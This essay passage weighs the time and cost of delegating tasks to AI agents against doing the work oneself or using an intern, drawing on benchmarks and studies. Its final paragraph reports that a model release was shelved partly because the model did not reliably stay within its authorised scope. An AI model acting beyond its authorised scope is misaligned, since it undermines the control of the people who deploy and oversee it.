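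More recent tests mostly leave out review time. *FinancialAuditBench* reports median running times of seven to 12 minutes for agents, compared with an estimated two to 12 hours for auditors, but neither figure includes senior staff's review or any corrections. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, with 22% fewer output tokens. Shorter output might be quicker to review, but confirming that would require timing the reviewers.

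### Partial results and several agents

A failed attempt is often worth keeping. If the supervisor in the eight-hour example can reuse half the work from each failed attempt, her expected time falls from 6.1 hours to 3.8. She would save time even if the agent never fully succeeded, because giving instructions, checking the result and doing the other half herself would take 5.5 hours instead of eight.

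Delegating to an agent seems to save time in systematic reviews, which collect and combine the published evidence on a question, even when the agent's work needs correcting. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), experts said that data extracted by AI reduced their workload because it gave them a starting point to correct. But if an agent has misunderstood the question, the supervisor may spend an hour finding that out and still have no usable work.

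The model also assumes that she has one task and must finish it. Suppose instead that she has many equally useful eight-hour tasks, runs several agents at once and abandons any task an agent fails. Each attempt takes an hour and a half of her time, so she can supervise about five in an eight-hour day. At a 43% success rate, she averages 2.3 finished tasks a day, compared with one if she works alone.

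More agents would not help her, because review capacity doesn't grow with their output (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). She would also miss more failures. If she misses one failure in ten, about three go undetected every ten days. At 40 hours each, those three would take up 120 hours, more than she worked in those ten days.

### Inference cost and an intern's pay

Inference, the computation used to run a model, costs little for a single task. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives average costs per task on Artificial Analysis's general index of $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. If the supervisor's time is worth $60 an hour, a $4 attempt raises the break-even success rate on the eight-hour task by less than one percentage point. At $150 per attempt, the budget for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, the rate would rise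 from 19% to 50%.

Heavy use can cost far more than an intern. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at outside customers' prices, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, though that covered several agents. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. They found that when an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, she made only about 10% more commits. The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted, since staff also used agents for analysis, research and planning. Agarwal and colleagues consider the engineers' own time the larger cost.

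Interns improve, which the model omits. Suppose a new intern saves her supervisor the same 1.9 hours per task as the agent, but by the twelfth week needs only 45 minutes of instructions and checks per task and succeeds 90% of the time. The saving is then about 6.4 hours per task. With one such task a week and steady progress, the intern saves the supervisor 50 hours over the internship, and the agent saves 23. The supervisor could therefore spend up to 27 hours on mentoring without losing the intern's advantage. This comparison excludes the intern's pay and any benefit from hiring a trained person afterwards. The numbers are invented, and the agent would look better if the intern learned slowly or the supervisor had many small tasks.

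A company can pass some of its experience on to agents by writing it down. In an experiment in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), professionals each reviewed about 15 extracted points of know-how to be shared with either an AI system or a colleague. About a quarter removed a point, and very few edited one. Recording such knowledge may therefore take little effort, but these results don't show how much it improves an agent's work.

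Agents also improve when developers release new models. This takes no effort from the supervisor, but she can't count on the timing. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.
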